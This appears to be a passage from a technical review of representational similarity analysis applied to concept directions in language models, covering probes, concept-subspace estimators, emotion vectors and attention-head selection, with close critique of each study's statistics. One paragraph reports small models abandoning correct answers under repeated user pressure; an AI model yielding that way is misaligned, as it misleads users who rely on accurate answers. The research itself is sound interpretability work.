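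The utility study did not compute RSA. Its accuracy test uses only the sign of the difference between the projections of two descriptions, which often share most of their words. A projected matrix would contain the size of the difference for every pair of descriptions, about 46 million pairs if no description repeats, including pairs that the dataset never compares, such as building a sandcastle and forgetting a mask. Correlating the projected matrices for logistic regression and the difference in means would show whether the two methods space the descriptions similarly. The low cosine between their directions can't show this, because it doesn't take the descriptions into account.

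### Rhetorical questions

Yao and colleagues found closer scores among their probes for rhetorical questions. They used 971 questions from Reddit and 4,997 from Twitter, reduced each dataset's embeddings to 64 principal components, and fitted a difference in means, a logistic regression and a linear SVM. On Twitter, the logistic regression and SVM had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9, somewhat above the difference in means. On Reddit, all three probes nearly tied, with the logistic regression and SVM at 0.8 to 0.85.

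The table shows how closely pairs of probes agreed. Overlap is the number of questions in both probes' top or bottom fifth, divided by the number in either probe's.

| Comparison | Cosine | Spearman of projections | Overlap, top fifth | Overlap, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and SVM | Near 1 | Near 1 | High | High |
| Difference in means and trained probes, on Reddit | About 0.5 | About 0.6 | About 0.25 | About 0.5 |
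| Same method, trained on Twitter or on Reddit | 0.2 to 0.4 | Often 0.5 or less in deep layers | Often below 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The probes share 40 per cent of their top fifths, an overlap of 0.25, whereas two unrelated probes would share 20 per cent. They share 67 per cent of their bottom fifths, an overlap of 0.5. If the projections were jointly normal with a Spearman correlation of 0.6, the probes would share about half of each fifth. The actual probes therefore agree more on which questions are plainly informational than on which are the most rhetorical.

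Probes trained on either the Reddit or the Twitter dataset still had an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but they ranked different texts highest. Yao and colleagues compared the rankings using difference-in-means directions from layer 48 of Qwen3-32B. The Reddit direction ranked an argument built around several rhetorical questions first, while the Twitter direction ranked it 15th. The top text for the Twitter direction was a paragraph of legal advice with a closing joke, which the Reddit direction ranked 230th. Yao and colleagues concluded that the Reddit direction responds to extended argument and the Twitter direction to short, local uses of question form.

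Yao and colleagues offered length as supporting evidence. The top 1 per cent of Reddit paragraphs averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction. But 1 per cent of this dataset is at most ten paragraphs, and both figures are more than twice the overall average of 58.5 tokens, so both directions may partly track length. They also steered the Qwen model with the difference in means from Twitter, which made its questions more rhetorical. Since they did not steer with the trained probes, this experiment can't show whether probes with similar scores have similar effects.

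Yao and colleagues did not compute RSA either. For two single directions, RSA would add little to their rank correlations, because with normally distributed projections a Spearman correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an RSA correlation of about 0.4 on squared distances. A projected matrix would be more useful for testing their conclusion that several directions encode rhetorical questions. One could project the same questions onto the plane spanned by the difference in means and the logistic regression direction, once using the Twitter directions and once using the Reddit directions. If the two planes are the same, the projected matrices will match when computed from orthonormal bases, even if no single Twitter direction matches a Reddit one. If the matrices differ, the two datasets rely on different dimensions of the embedding. Computing the correlation only among rhetorical questions would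 avoid the block effect.

### Five estimators of a concept subspace

A concept with more than two values usually needs several directions, which together span a subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five supervised ways to estimate it:

- Multinomial logistic regression uses the weight vectors of a linear classifier, one for each class.
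- Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions with the highest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them.
- Centroid principal component analysis takes the principal components of the class averages.
- The covariance method uses the covariance between the embeddings and the class labels (with two classes, the difference in means).
- LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, whitens the embeddings, finds their covariance with the labels, and transforms the result back.

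They judged each subspace by training new linear classifiers. Retention is a classifier's accuracy at detecting the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is its accuracy on what remains after removing the subspace. Two other criteria measure the error in predicting a second concept. Purity is that error inside the subspace, and interference is that error after removing it. A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference.

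The table shows retention and leakage, in per cent, for a person's gender in BERT embeddings of short biographies and for phones (speech sounds) in the speech model HuBERT.

| Estimator | Gender, retention | Gender, leakage | Phones, retention | Phones, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 87.0 | 85.6 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Centroid components | 99.2 | 58.2 | 76.6 | 29.6 |
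| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 76.6 | 29.6 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 82.6 | 29.6 |
| Guessing the commonest class | 53.5 | 53.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

All five estimators retained gender almost perfectly, so retention alone would not distinguish them. But after the logistic regression or discriminant direction was removed, a new classifier still detected gender with about 99 per cent accuracy. The same happened with logistic regression in the utility study. The embeddings encode gender redundantly, so a probe can detect it accurately using only part of that information. Naowarat and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about a concept's structure from a single high-retention subspace.

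LEACE has the retention of discriminant analysis and the leakage of the covariance method because it measures the concept with the discriminant's weights (the filter) but removes it along the covariance directions (the pattern). For gender, its projected matrix must equal that of discriminant analysis up to a scale factor, provided both use the same covariance estimates. The two methods could therefore have an RSA correlation of 1 even though leakage is 58.6 per cent for one and 99.0 per cent for the other.

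LEACE guarantees complete removal of a concept only on the data used to fit it. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 people and tested it on 40 others, a classifier still identified the speaker in 54.4 per cent of speech frames after removal, compared with 2.7 per cent by guessing. The utility study also found incomplete removal, though to a lesser degree, when it trained the new classifier on separate pairs.

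A classifier could predict gender, the second concept, from the covariance method's profession subspace with an error of only 0.8 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for discriminant analysis. Distances between biographies in the covariance subspace may therefore partly reflect gender, but the classifier's error doesn't measure how much, because a classifier can amplify even a small difference.

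Naowarat and colleagues did not compute RSA. Correlating a projected matrix with a hypothesis matrix for gender, among biographies from the same profession, would show how strongly gender affects the distances. For speech, one could average the embeddings for each of the 39 phones, project the averages onto each estimator's subspace, and compare the 741 pairwise distances with a hypothesis matrix based on how people articulate the sounds. This could test whether "b" lies closer to "p" than to "s", which retention does not measure because it only tracks whether a classifier can tell the phones apart.

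### Equal prediction with different explanations in brain data

Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, computed an RSA correlation, which they called "subject-space concordance". Their items were people, each represented by a matrix of correlations between parts of the brain. Two datasets included people with and without Alzheimer's disease (structural MRI scans from 215 people and EEG recordings from 65), and a third included people with and without autism (functional MRI scans from 871). They kept these matrices fixed and changed only how they measured the distance between people, rather than comparing concept directions.

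The Frobenius distance is the Euclidean distance between the entries of two matrices. The trace distance is half the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the matrices' difference. Suppose the difference between two people's matrices has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the difference for another pair of people has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The trace distance is 1 for both pairs, but the Frobenius distance is 1.41 for the first and 1 for the second, because it gives more weight to differences concentrated in a few dimensions.

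Amoroso and colleagues trained an SVM on each distance to predict the diagnosis. To explain its decisions, they suppressed one brain part at a time and recorded how much the SVM's output changed. They ranked the parts by the average change, and separately by how much this average differed between patients and controls.

| Measure | Structural MRI | Functional MRI | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Frobenius | 0.825 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
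| AUROC, trace | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.688 |
| RSA correlation between the distances | 0.915 | 0.619 | 0.981 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Spearman, overall importance | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Spearman, patient–control difference | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The two distances predicted the diagnosis about equally well in every dataset. Yet in functional MRI, they typically shared fewer than four of a person's ten nearest neighbours. In structural MRI, the RSA correlation was 0.915, but the two rankings of brain patches by how well they distinguish patients from controls correlated at only 0.47. The block effect can't explain the high RSA correlation, because people with the same diagnosis were hardly closer together than people with different ones. Judging how low 0.47 is would also require knowing how well two rankings agree when they come from the same distance but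 different groups of people.

Amoroso and colleagues then repeated the analysis with random subsets of the brain parts. With 10 per cent of the regions in functional MRI, the RSA correlation between the two distances rose from 0.619 to 0.939. But the AUROC fell from about 0.70 to below 0.6, and the share of people given the same predicted diagnosis under both distances fell from 87 to 76 per cent. The two sets of distances had become more alike overall, but the small part of them that carries information about the diagnosis had shrunk.

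## Emotion vectors: extraction from reading and from writing

The studies of directions for utility, rhetorical questions and gender compared extraction methods without computing RSA. In April 2026, Jihoon Jeong published two preprints on emotion vectors, which are concept directions for emotions such as fear or pride. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* extracted the vectors from small models while they read emotional passages or wrote emotional stories, and scored both methods. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* repeated the comparison with RSA.

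Both preprints adapt a method from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards. They then averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions.

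### Cosines between concept vectors

Each row in Jeong's matrices stands for a concept, here an emotion, whereas the rows in most of the earlier matrices stood for items. The study of Schwartz's 20 values also used concepts as rows. The entry for happy and sad is the cosine between their vectors, so 21 emotions give 210 pairwise entries.

This matrix of cosines describes how the emotions relate to one another, but not how far apart any single vector places the passages. The sign of a vector now matters. Reversing the happy vector flips the sign of all 20 of its cosines with the other emotions, but leaves its projected matrix over the passages unchanged. The length of a vector no longer matters, because cosines don't depend on it, so an emotion that barely changes the activations counts as much as one that changes them a lot.

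For its main results, Jeong's second paper uses a difference in means, averaging the embeddings of each emotion's passages and subtracting the mean over all 21 emotions. The cosines between these 21 centred averages form a full matrix, with no projection involved. Anything that distinguishes the happy passages from the sad ones, such as topic or length, can affect the matrix along with emotion.

The cosines also depend on what one subtracts. Suppose the average embeddings are (2, 0) for happy, (−1, 1) for sad and (−1, −1) for angry, so their mean is (0, 0), and neutral text lies at (−3, −1).

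| Pair | Cosine after subtracting the mean over emotions | Cosine after subtracting neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Sad and angry | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Happy and sad | −0.71 | 0.83 |
| Happy and angry | −0.71 | 0.98 |

Changing the baseline turns sad and angry from the most similar pair into the least similar, even though the three averages, and so the Euclidean distances between them, stay the same. As a baseline, Jeong's first paper subtracts neutral text, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean over emotions.

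### Seven comparisons out of seven

Jeong's first paper used 20 emotions. For reading, each model processed three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong took the embedding of the last token. For writing, the model produced ten stories per emotion from five prompt templates, and Jeong took the embedding at the midpoint of each story. Both methods used embeddings from the middle layer. The separation score is the mean cosine over all 190 pairs of emotion vectors, and lower values count as better. Instruct models, unlike base models, have had extra training in following instructions.

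| Model | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, instruct | 0.357 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.439 | 0.597 |

Vectors extracted from writing separated the emotions better than those extracted from reading in all seven comparisons. But separation is a single average over the whole matrix, so swapping the labels "happy" and "hostile" would not change it. Twenty random vectors in thousands of dimensions would separate better than any in the table, because their mean cosine would be near zero.

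Subtracting neutral text makes the score even harder to interpret, because the same neutral average is subtracted from all 20 vectors. If the emotion averages and the neutral average differed only by noise, and all were equally noisy, the mean cosine would still be 0.5. The paper describes this subtraction only for writing, but Jeong probably applied it to reading as well. The emotion vectors from reading in Gemma-3 1B have a mean cosine of 0.598, which would be surprisingly low without the subtraction, since even unrelated neutral sentences have a mean cosine of about 0.99.

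A difference in separation also doesn't imply a difference in geometry. If every cosine from reading were 0.3 higher than the corresponding cosine from writing, the RSA correlation between the two matrices would be 1. Conversely, two methods with equal separation could have unrelated matrices.

The baseline also affects another of the paper's conclusions. No model gave opposite emotions a negative cosine (happy and sad had 0.32 in SmolLM2), and Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions from pleasant to unpleasant, though anisotropy may also play a part. But subtracting the mean over emotions makes the vectors add up to zero, which forces every emotion to have a negative cosine with at least one other. Sofroniew and colleagues used that baseline, so the signs of their cosines aren't comparable with Jeong's. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur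 and colleagues, 2026) found a pleasant–unpleasant axis in two small open models. The first principal component of the emotion vectors correlated with pleasantness at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other.

Jeong reports that the advantage of writing over reading is statistically significant (p = 0.007), with a Cohen's d of −107.5. Both figures come from SmolLM2 alone. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and by convention 0.8 is large. Leaving out one story at a time gave ten mean cosines that averaged 0.337, and leaving out one passage at a time gave three that averaged 0.653. Each set had a standard deviation of about 0.003, and dividing the difference of 0.316 by 0.003 gives an effect size above 100.

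However, any two of the ten values share eight of their nine stories, so they are bound to be nearly equal. Decoding was also deterministic, so ten stories from five templates may be five stories used twice. The standard deviation measures how much the average depends on any one story, not how much the advantage varies between models. Across the seven comparisons in the table, the average difference is 0.147 with a standard deviation of 0.084, which gives an effect size of about −1.7. This is still large, but the seven models come from only three developers. The p-value of 0.007 adds little because it is the lowest the test can return for groups of ten and three.

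Even a reliable difference would not show that writing itself separates emotions better, because the two methods also differed in the number of texts, the position of the token and the texts themselves. A prompt such as "write a sad story" also names the emotion, so the activations may partly encode the word "sad".

### One set of passages, twelve models

Jeong's second paper used only reading for its main results. It added "neutral" as a 21st category and covered twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one base and one instruct version from each of six families. All the models read the same passages.

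Five of the families agreed closely. The ten RSA correlations between their instruct models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. The highest was between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each base model correlated with its own instruct version at 0.92 or more, so instruction training hardly changed the geometry. The extraction was also precise, since the matrices correlated at 0.99999 when Jeong extracted the vectors from one Llama model with two software libraries.

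But the models may agree because they read the same words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined this with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. Although the stories did not name the emotion they depicted, averaging the vectors of a story's words separated each emotion from eleven others with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the Claude study on Gemma 2 27B and found much of the emotion geometry already present in the static embeddings that enter the model's first layer.

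A useful control for Jeong's result would be a 21-by-21 matrix computed from averaged word vectors of the same passages. If it also correlated with the models' matrices at about 0.8, the models' agreement might show little more than that they respond to the same vocabulary. The number of passages is also unclear, since the main text mentions several for each emotion but an appendix mentions 21 in total. If there was only one passage per emotion, the matrix would compare 21 particular texts, which is much weaker evidence about the 21 emotions.

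The choice of layer also has a problem. For each model, Jeong picked the layer where the 21 centred vectors had the lowest mean cosine, reasoning that they are best separated there. But if the vectors have equal lengths, centring fixes their mean cosine at −1/20 (−0.05) however they are arranged, and unequal lengths can only raise it. The criterion therefore mostly selects layers where the vectors have similar lengths, which are not necessarily the layers where emotions are most distinct. This doesn't undermine the agreement between the models.

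Jeong also used RSA to test whether models that behave differently represent emotions differently. Under repeated pressure from a user, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned a correct answer in 8 of 10 scenarios, and Llama 3.2 3B in 2 of 10. Llama also followed format constraints better. The two models' emotion matrices still correlated at 0.81, so Jeong concludes that the behavioural difference arises outside the emotion representation. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and there was little reason to expect yielding to pressure to depend on how a model arranges emotions in third-person passages. Jeong rightly gives no ordinary p-value for this correlation in the text, because the entries of a distance matrix are not independent, but the accompanying figure's title includes one of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹.

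### Anisotropy and rescaling

The sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, did not fit the pattern. Its base model correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the eleven other models, including its own instruct version (0.19). It was also extremely anisotropic. Its activations for twenty neutral sentences had a mean cosine of 0.997, compared with 0.49 to 0.85 in the five families that agreed.

Jeong first tried to correct for this by rescaling each matrix, subtracting a constant based on the model's anisotropy and dividing by the standard deviation of the entries. This cannot change the RSA correlation. The rescaling replaces each entry *x* with (*x* − *a*)/*b*, where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* is positive. The order of the entries stays the same, so Spearman's correlation does too. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two matrices divided by the product of their standard deviations. Subtracting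 *a* changes neither the covariance nor the product, and dividing by *b* scales both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

A nonlinear transformation, such as a logarithm, can change Pearson's correlation, but Spearman's changes only if the transformation reorders the entries. Changing the order normally requires altering the vectors before computing their cosines. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by taking enough principal components of activations on neutral text to cover half the variance in those activations, and removing them from the emotion vectors. Hollowell applied the same correction to Gemma 2 27B, where it removed 18 per cent of the vectors' variance. Another option is to remove the influence of a third matrix from both matrices being compared, as Leutenegger did with image amplitude.

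Jeong reports anisotropy next to each correlation and treats comparisons as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95. This warning is reasonable, but Jeong is less convincing in attributing Gemma's low correlations to noise, including rounding error. Gemma's mean cosine of 0.997 means that each activation consists of a shared vector plus an individual part roughly 5.5 per cent as long, while the study's 16-bit numbers round each entry by at most about 0.05 per cent. Errors can accumulate over layers, and the model produced invalid values from about layer 12, but the vectors came from layer 9. Rounding alone therefore seems unlikely to have erased the geometry. Repeating the extraction with 32-bit numbers would show whether it did.

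Perhaps a few strong dimensions dominate Gemma's matrix. The emotion vectors are already centred, which removes the average activation but not differences in how strongly passages express the shared direction. The spread of the cosines fits this explanation. Their standard deviation is 0.333, about what random vectors in nine dimensions would have, compared with 0.09 to 0.13 in the other five families. Recomputing the matrix after removing the leading principal components from the activations would test this explanation.

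Jeong interprets this spread in two opposite ways. The paper first defines a high spread as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well, and a low spread combined with high anisotropy as a sign of an immature representation. But its example of immaturity is Gemma's base model, which has the highest spread of all twelve models. The paper later finds that spread falls as models grow (Spearman −0.89) and concludes that larger models distinguish emotions better, although under its first definition a lower spread would mean they distinguish emotions less well. Anisotropy also falls with size, and that result doesn't depend on the definition of spread, but the spread cannot support the claim that emotion representations mature with size.

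### Two methods in one model

Jeong then compared reading and writing within two instruct models. The first paper had run these models with 8-bit integers to save memory, so the second paper repeated the first paper's writing method with 16-bit numbers. The table shows the RSA correlations.

| Comparison | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing, both 16-bit | 0.091 | 0.355 |
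| Writing with two sets of implementation choices | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Writing, 16-bit and 8-bit | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16-bit and writing at 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Instruct models from the five closely agreeing families correlated at 0.74 or more when they read the same passages. Within one model, reading and writing at 16 bits correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral and 0.36 in Llama. On these numbers, the extraction method affects the matrix more than the choice among those five families does. Jeong separates three sources of disagreement: the method itself, implementation choices within writing, and numerical precision. The last comparison mixes all three, and the other three comparisons do not isolate their sources as well as Jeong suggests.

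The comparison of implementation choices bundles eight changes:

- five prompt templates or one
- ten stories per prompt or one
- deterministic or random decoding
- a limit of 256 or 100 tokens
- the embedding at the story's midpoint or at its last token
- the middle layer or the "best" layer
- with or without the model's chat format
- subtracting neutral text or the mean over emotions

The paper describes the second set of choices inconsistently. It equates this set with the 8-bit run in one place, but if that were right, the set's correlation with the 16-bit run in Mistral would have to be 0.215, not 0.019. The list of eight changes only makes sense if there was a separate 16-bit run, which apparently used a single, randomly sampled story per emotion.

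A vector from one random story is very noisy, and Jeong reports no repeat run to measure the noise. If two such runs with different random seeds correlated at 0.1, we would expect even a noiseless matrix of the same geometry to correlate with either run at only √0.1, or 0.32. The correlations of 0.02 and 0.03 may therefore be partly due to too few stories rather than a change in geometry. Hollowell cites them as evidence that implementation choices can eliminate agreement between studies. The correlations do show that a description such as "vectors from generated text" is too vague to reproduce a matrix, but they don't show which of the eight choices matters.

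The baseline is a plausible candidate, since changing it reversed the order of the cosines in the example above. The choice of layer seems less likely, at least among later layers. In Hollowell's study, matrices from layers 27 to 34 of 46 correlated at 0.999 with the one from layer 31.

The reading vectors came from the last token at layer 12 or 13 of 32, with the mean over emotions as the baseline. The writing vectors came from the midpoint at the middle layer, with neutral text as the baseline. The correlations of 0.09 and 0.36 therefore reflect differences in position, layer and baseline as well as any difference between reading and writing. Isolating that last difference would require keeping the other three the same and, ideally, having the model read its own stories in a separate pass without the prompt that asked for them.

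Precision affects what the model writes as well as how it represents the text. Even with deterministic decoding, a small rounding difference can change one word, after which the rest of the story may diverge. The 16-bit and 8-bit matrices may therefore come from different stories. Hollowell compared 16-bit with 32-bit extraction on the same stories. Every emotion vector had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with its counterpart, but this is a much smaller change in precision than going to 8 bits, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Running the 8-bit model on the stories written at 16 bits would show how much of the disagreement comes from the text. The choice of texts can have a large effect. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the second principal component correlated with arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is) at up to 0.45 with stories written by a Gemma model, but below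 0.21 with stories written by an Apertus model.

The Mistral results are also hard to explain as the sum of three separate sources of disagreement. The matrix from reading at 16 bits correlated at 0.409 with the matrix from writing at 8 bits, but at only 0.091 with the one from writing at 16 bits, so the matrices were more alike when both precision and method differed than when only the method did. Perhaps the 16-bit stories gave unusually noisy vectors. Repeating the runs and bootstrapping over the 20 emotions that both methods share would show whether this difference, or the one between Mistral and Llama, is more than chance.

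Jeong presents the second paper as an extension of the first, not a correction. It describes the first paper as having measured the agreement between reading at 16 bits and writing at 8 bits, but that paper reported only separation. A low RSA correlation between two methods does not show which of them has the lower mean cosine. Jeong does revise the earlier claim that writing has an advantage, now saying that it holds for one particular set of implementation choices and may not hold for others. Four of the seven comparisons used models at 8 bits, and precision can change the vectors from writing considerably. Jeong is the sole author of both preprints, and the RSA comparisons of methods cover only two models, so the exact correlations deserve less weight than the general finding that the extraction procedure can change the matrix.

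### Prompts and layers in a larger study

A larger study shows that the choice of prompt can change the size of a correlation without changing the main conclusion. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one can recover a language model's internal arrangement of words from its answers. The study uses eight instruct models and 5,000 common English nouns, so each row of its matrix stands for a word.

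The model gave two kinds of answers. In forced choice, it saw a noun with 16 other nouns and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 trials, which together paired it with every other noun once. In free association, the model named five words that a noun brought to mind, and repeated this 126 times. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar answers.

The researchers placed each noun in four contexts to get its embedding. They subtracted the mean over all nouns before computing cosines, to reduce the effect of anisotropy. The table shows the Pearson RSA correlation between the embeddings and the answers, averaged over layers and models.

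| Context for the embedding | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 sentences from the web | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| "What is the meaning of the word …?" | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Instructions for forced choice, without the 16 options | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instructions for free association | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The context changed the correlation by up to 0.11, but forced choice gave a much higher correlation than free association in all four contexts. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this difference to the design of the tasks. Forced choice compares every noun with the same set of words, whereas free associations come from an open vocabulary and rarely overlap.

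The two sets of instructions gave the same correlations, so matching the context to the task made no visible difference. The prompts that focus on a single word also raised the correlation with matrices that don't depend on the model's answers. It rose from 0.15 to 0.21 with FastText, a set of static word vectors, and from 0.57 to about 0.80 with the average matrix of the other seven models. A prompt about one word thus seems to give a clearer embedding of that word in general, while averaging over 50 sentences mixes different senses and topics.

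The layer that best matched forced choice also depended on the context. With the three prompts that focus on one word, the match peaked on average about 30 per cent of the way through the network, but with the web sentences it peaked at about 72 per cent. A researcher who picked a layer with one kind of prompt and then used another could underestimate the match considerably. In early and middle layers, the correlation was 0.47 with those three prompts and 0.31 with the web sentences.

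These correlations don't show how similar the embedding matrices from two contexts are. Two matrices that correlate with a third at 0.35 and 0.46 could correlate with each other at anything from −0.67 to 0.99. Measuring how much the context changes the geometry requires correlating the embedding matrices directly, as Jeong did for reading and writing.

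## Attention heads and concept maps tested against a hypothesised matrix

The emotion and word-association studies measured matrices and then interpreted them. Researchers can also start with a hypothesised matrix and check whether the model's matrix matches it. A match shows that the embeddings contain the hypothesised arrangement, but not that the model uses it to produce its answers. Two studies from 2026 tested both whether the arrangement was present and whether the model used it, one for attention heads and the other for concepts such as the days of the week.

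### Two ways to select attention heads

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that gathers information from earlier tokens and adds an output vector to the current token's embedding. A large model has thousands of them. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked which heads represent a relation such as "opposite of".

The prompts covered seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plurals. Each prompt gave a few solved examples, such as hot–cold and big–small, followed by a new word. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. Four models received these prompts: two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7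 and 72 billion).

The first selection method, activation patching, looks for heads that affect the answer.

1. Run the intact prompts for one relation and format, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Corrupt the prompts by mismatching the examples (house–cold, eagle–small), so that they no longer show the relation.
3. Run a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
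4. Average this rise over all relations and formats, and rank the heads by it.

Adding up the outputs of the top few heads gives a function vector. The second method uses RSA to look for heads that represent the relation the same way across formats.

1. Record a head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
2. Write a hypothesis matrix with a 1 for every two prompts that show the same relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for all others.
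3. Compute Spearman's correlation between the two matrices over all 550,725 pairs, and rank the heads by it.

Summing the outputs of the top heads in this ranking gives a concept vector. Both matrices contain similarities instead of distances, which does not affect the correlation.

The researchers also wrote a rival matrix, with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a question type (open-ended or multiple choice). Scores on the two matrices are not directly comparable. In the relation matrix, 14 per cent of pairs match, so a head that made all of those pairs more similar than all other pairs would score only 0.60. In the question-type matrix, where 56 per cent of pairs match, the same separation would score 0.86. Comparing two heads on the same matrix avoids this problem.

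### Geometry and effect select different heads

Function vectors grouped by question type. Within a type they had a mean cosine of 0.90, even across relations, but two function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal if one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, with a mean cosine of 0.55 within a question type. Part of this contrast comes from how the heads were selected, since heads picked for matching the relation matrix will match it better than heads picked for something else. This selection effect doesn't explain the near-orthogonality of the function vectors. The use of letters as multiple-choice answers doesn't fully explain it either, since the grouping persisted when the model had to answer with the word itself.

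The two methods also picked different heads. The table compares the overlap between their top 100 heads with that between two random sets of 100 heads.

| Model | Heads in total | Shared, top 20 | Shared, top 100 | Expected by chance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

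The overlap is small but about three to seven times what chance would give, so the two properties are related. Both kinds of head tend to lie in the same layers, which may explain some of the overlap.

Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format. To rule this out, the researchers took the averages from one format and patched them into corrupted prompts of another, in the larger Llama model. The five strongest heads always included at least one of the top five function-vector heads and never one of the top five concept-vector heads. Patching a single head's average from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by as much as 23 percentage points, even though function vectors from these two formats are nearly orthogonal. Two vectors can therefore have similar effects on the output without resembling each other, and RSA would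 not detect this. When open-ended averages were patched into multiple-choice prompts, the largest effect was only 2 points, so the ranking of heads in that direction is not very informative.

### Steering within and across formats

Opiełka and colleagues then tried to steer the models with both kinds of vector. Their test prompts mixed two sets of examples, such as English antonyms and French translations, and the unsteered model usually continued with a translation. For "salty", the larger Llama model gave the first token of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and the antonym "sweet" 2 per cent. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector to the last token's embedding.

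| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31 and "dou" +27, which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

Across all relations and models, function vectors steered more strongly when the format of their source prompts matched that of the test prompt. Concept vectors had weaker but more consistent effects across formats. Concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of Spanish antonyms when the test prompt was in Spanish, which suggests that they represent "antonym" rather than "English antonym".

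The researchers chose the number of heads and the steering strength that maximised the average effect on antonym prompts across all three formats, so the table shows a favourable case. The chosen strengths were 10 or 15 times the heads' average output. Steering this strongly shows that later layers can respond to these heads, but not that they do so in ordinary use.

Without examples in the prompt, concept vectors had almost no effect. In an earlier version of the study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) reported that function vectors worked 58 per cent of the time in this setting in the larger Llama model, compared with 2 per cent for concept vectors. They interpret this to mean that concept vectors can strengthen a relation the prompt already shows but cannot introduce one.

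In the earlier version, a match with the hypothesis matrix and a correct answer could also each occur without the other. Accuracy and the RSA correlation rose together as prompts included more examples, up to about five. Yet concept vectors sometimes grouped prompts by the right relation even when the model answered wrongly. For the relations "previous" and "next", no head's RSA correlation exceeded 0.16, although the larger model gave the correct neighbour in familiar lists, such as weekdays, 98 per cent of the time. It apparently handled each kind of list differently. The low correlation was still informative, because it was consistent with the model's poor generalisation. On next-letter puzzles, accuracy fell from 35 per cent with the normal alphabet to zero after ten letters had changed places.

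The heads RSA selects seem to have some effect on the output. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Removing the heads with the largest patching effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than removing the same number of random heads. For the heads that best matched a same-pattern hypothesis matrix, the largest difference was 20.7 points. It was reached only after removing about a fifth of all heads, far more than the one to five that make up a concept vector, and the random sets were not matched for layer. Still, removing the RSA-selected heads lowered accuracy more than random removal in all 17 models. Patching may miss such heads because it restores one head at a time, whereas the output may depend on many of them together.

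### Imposing an order on the weekdays

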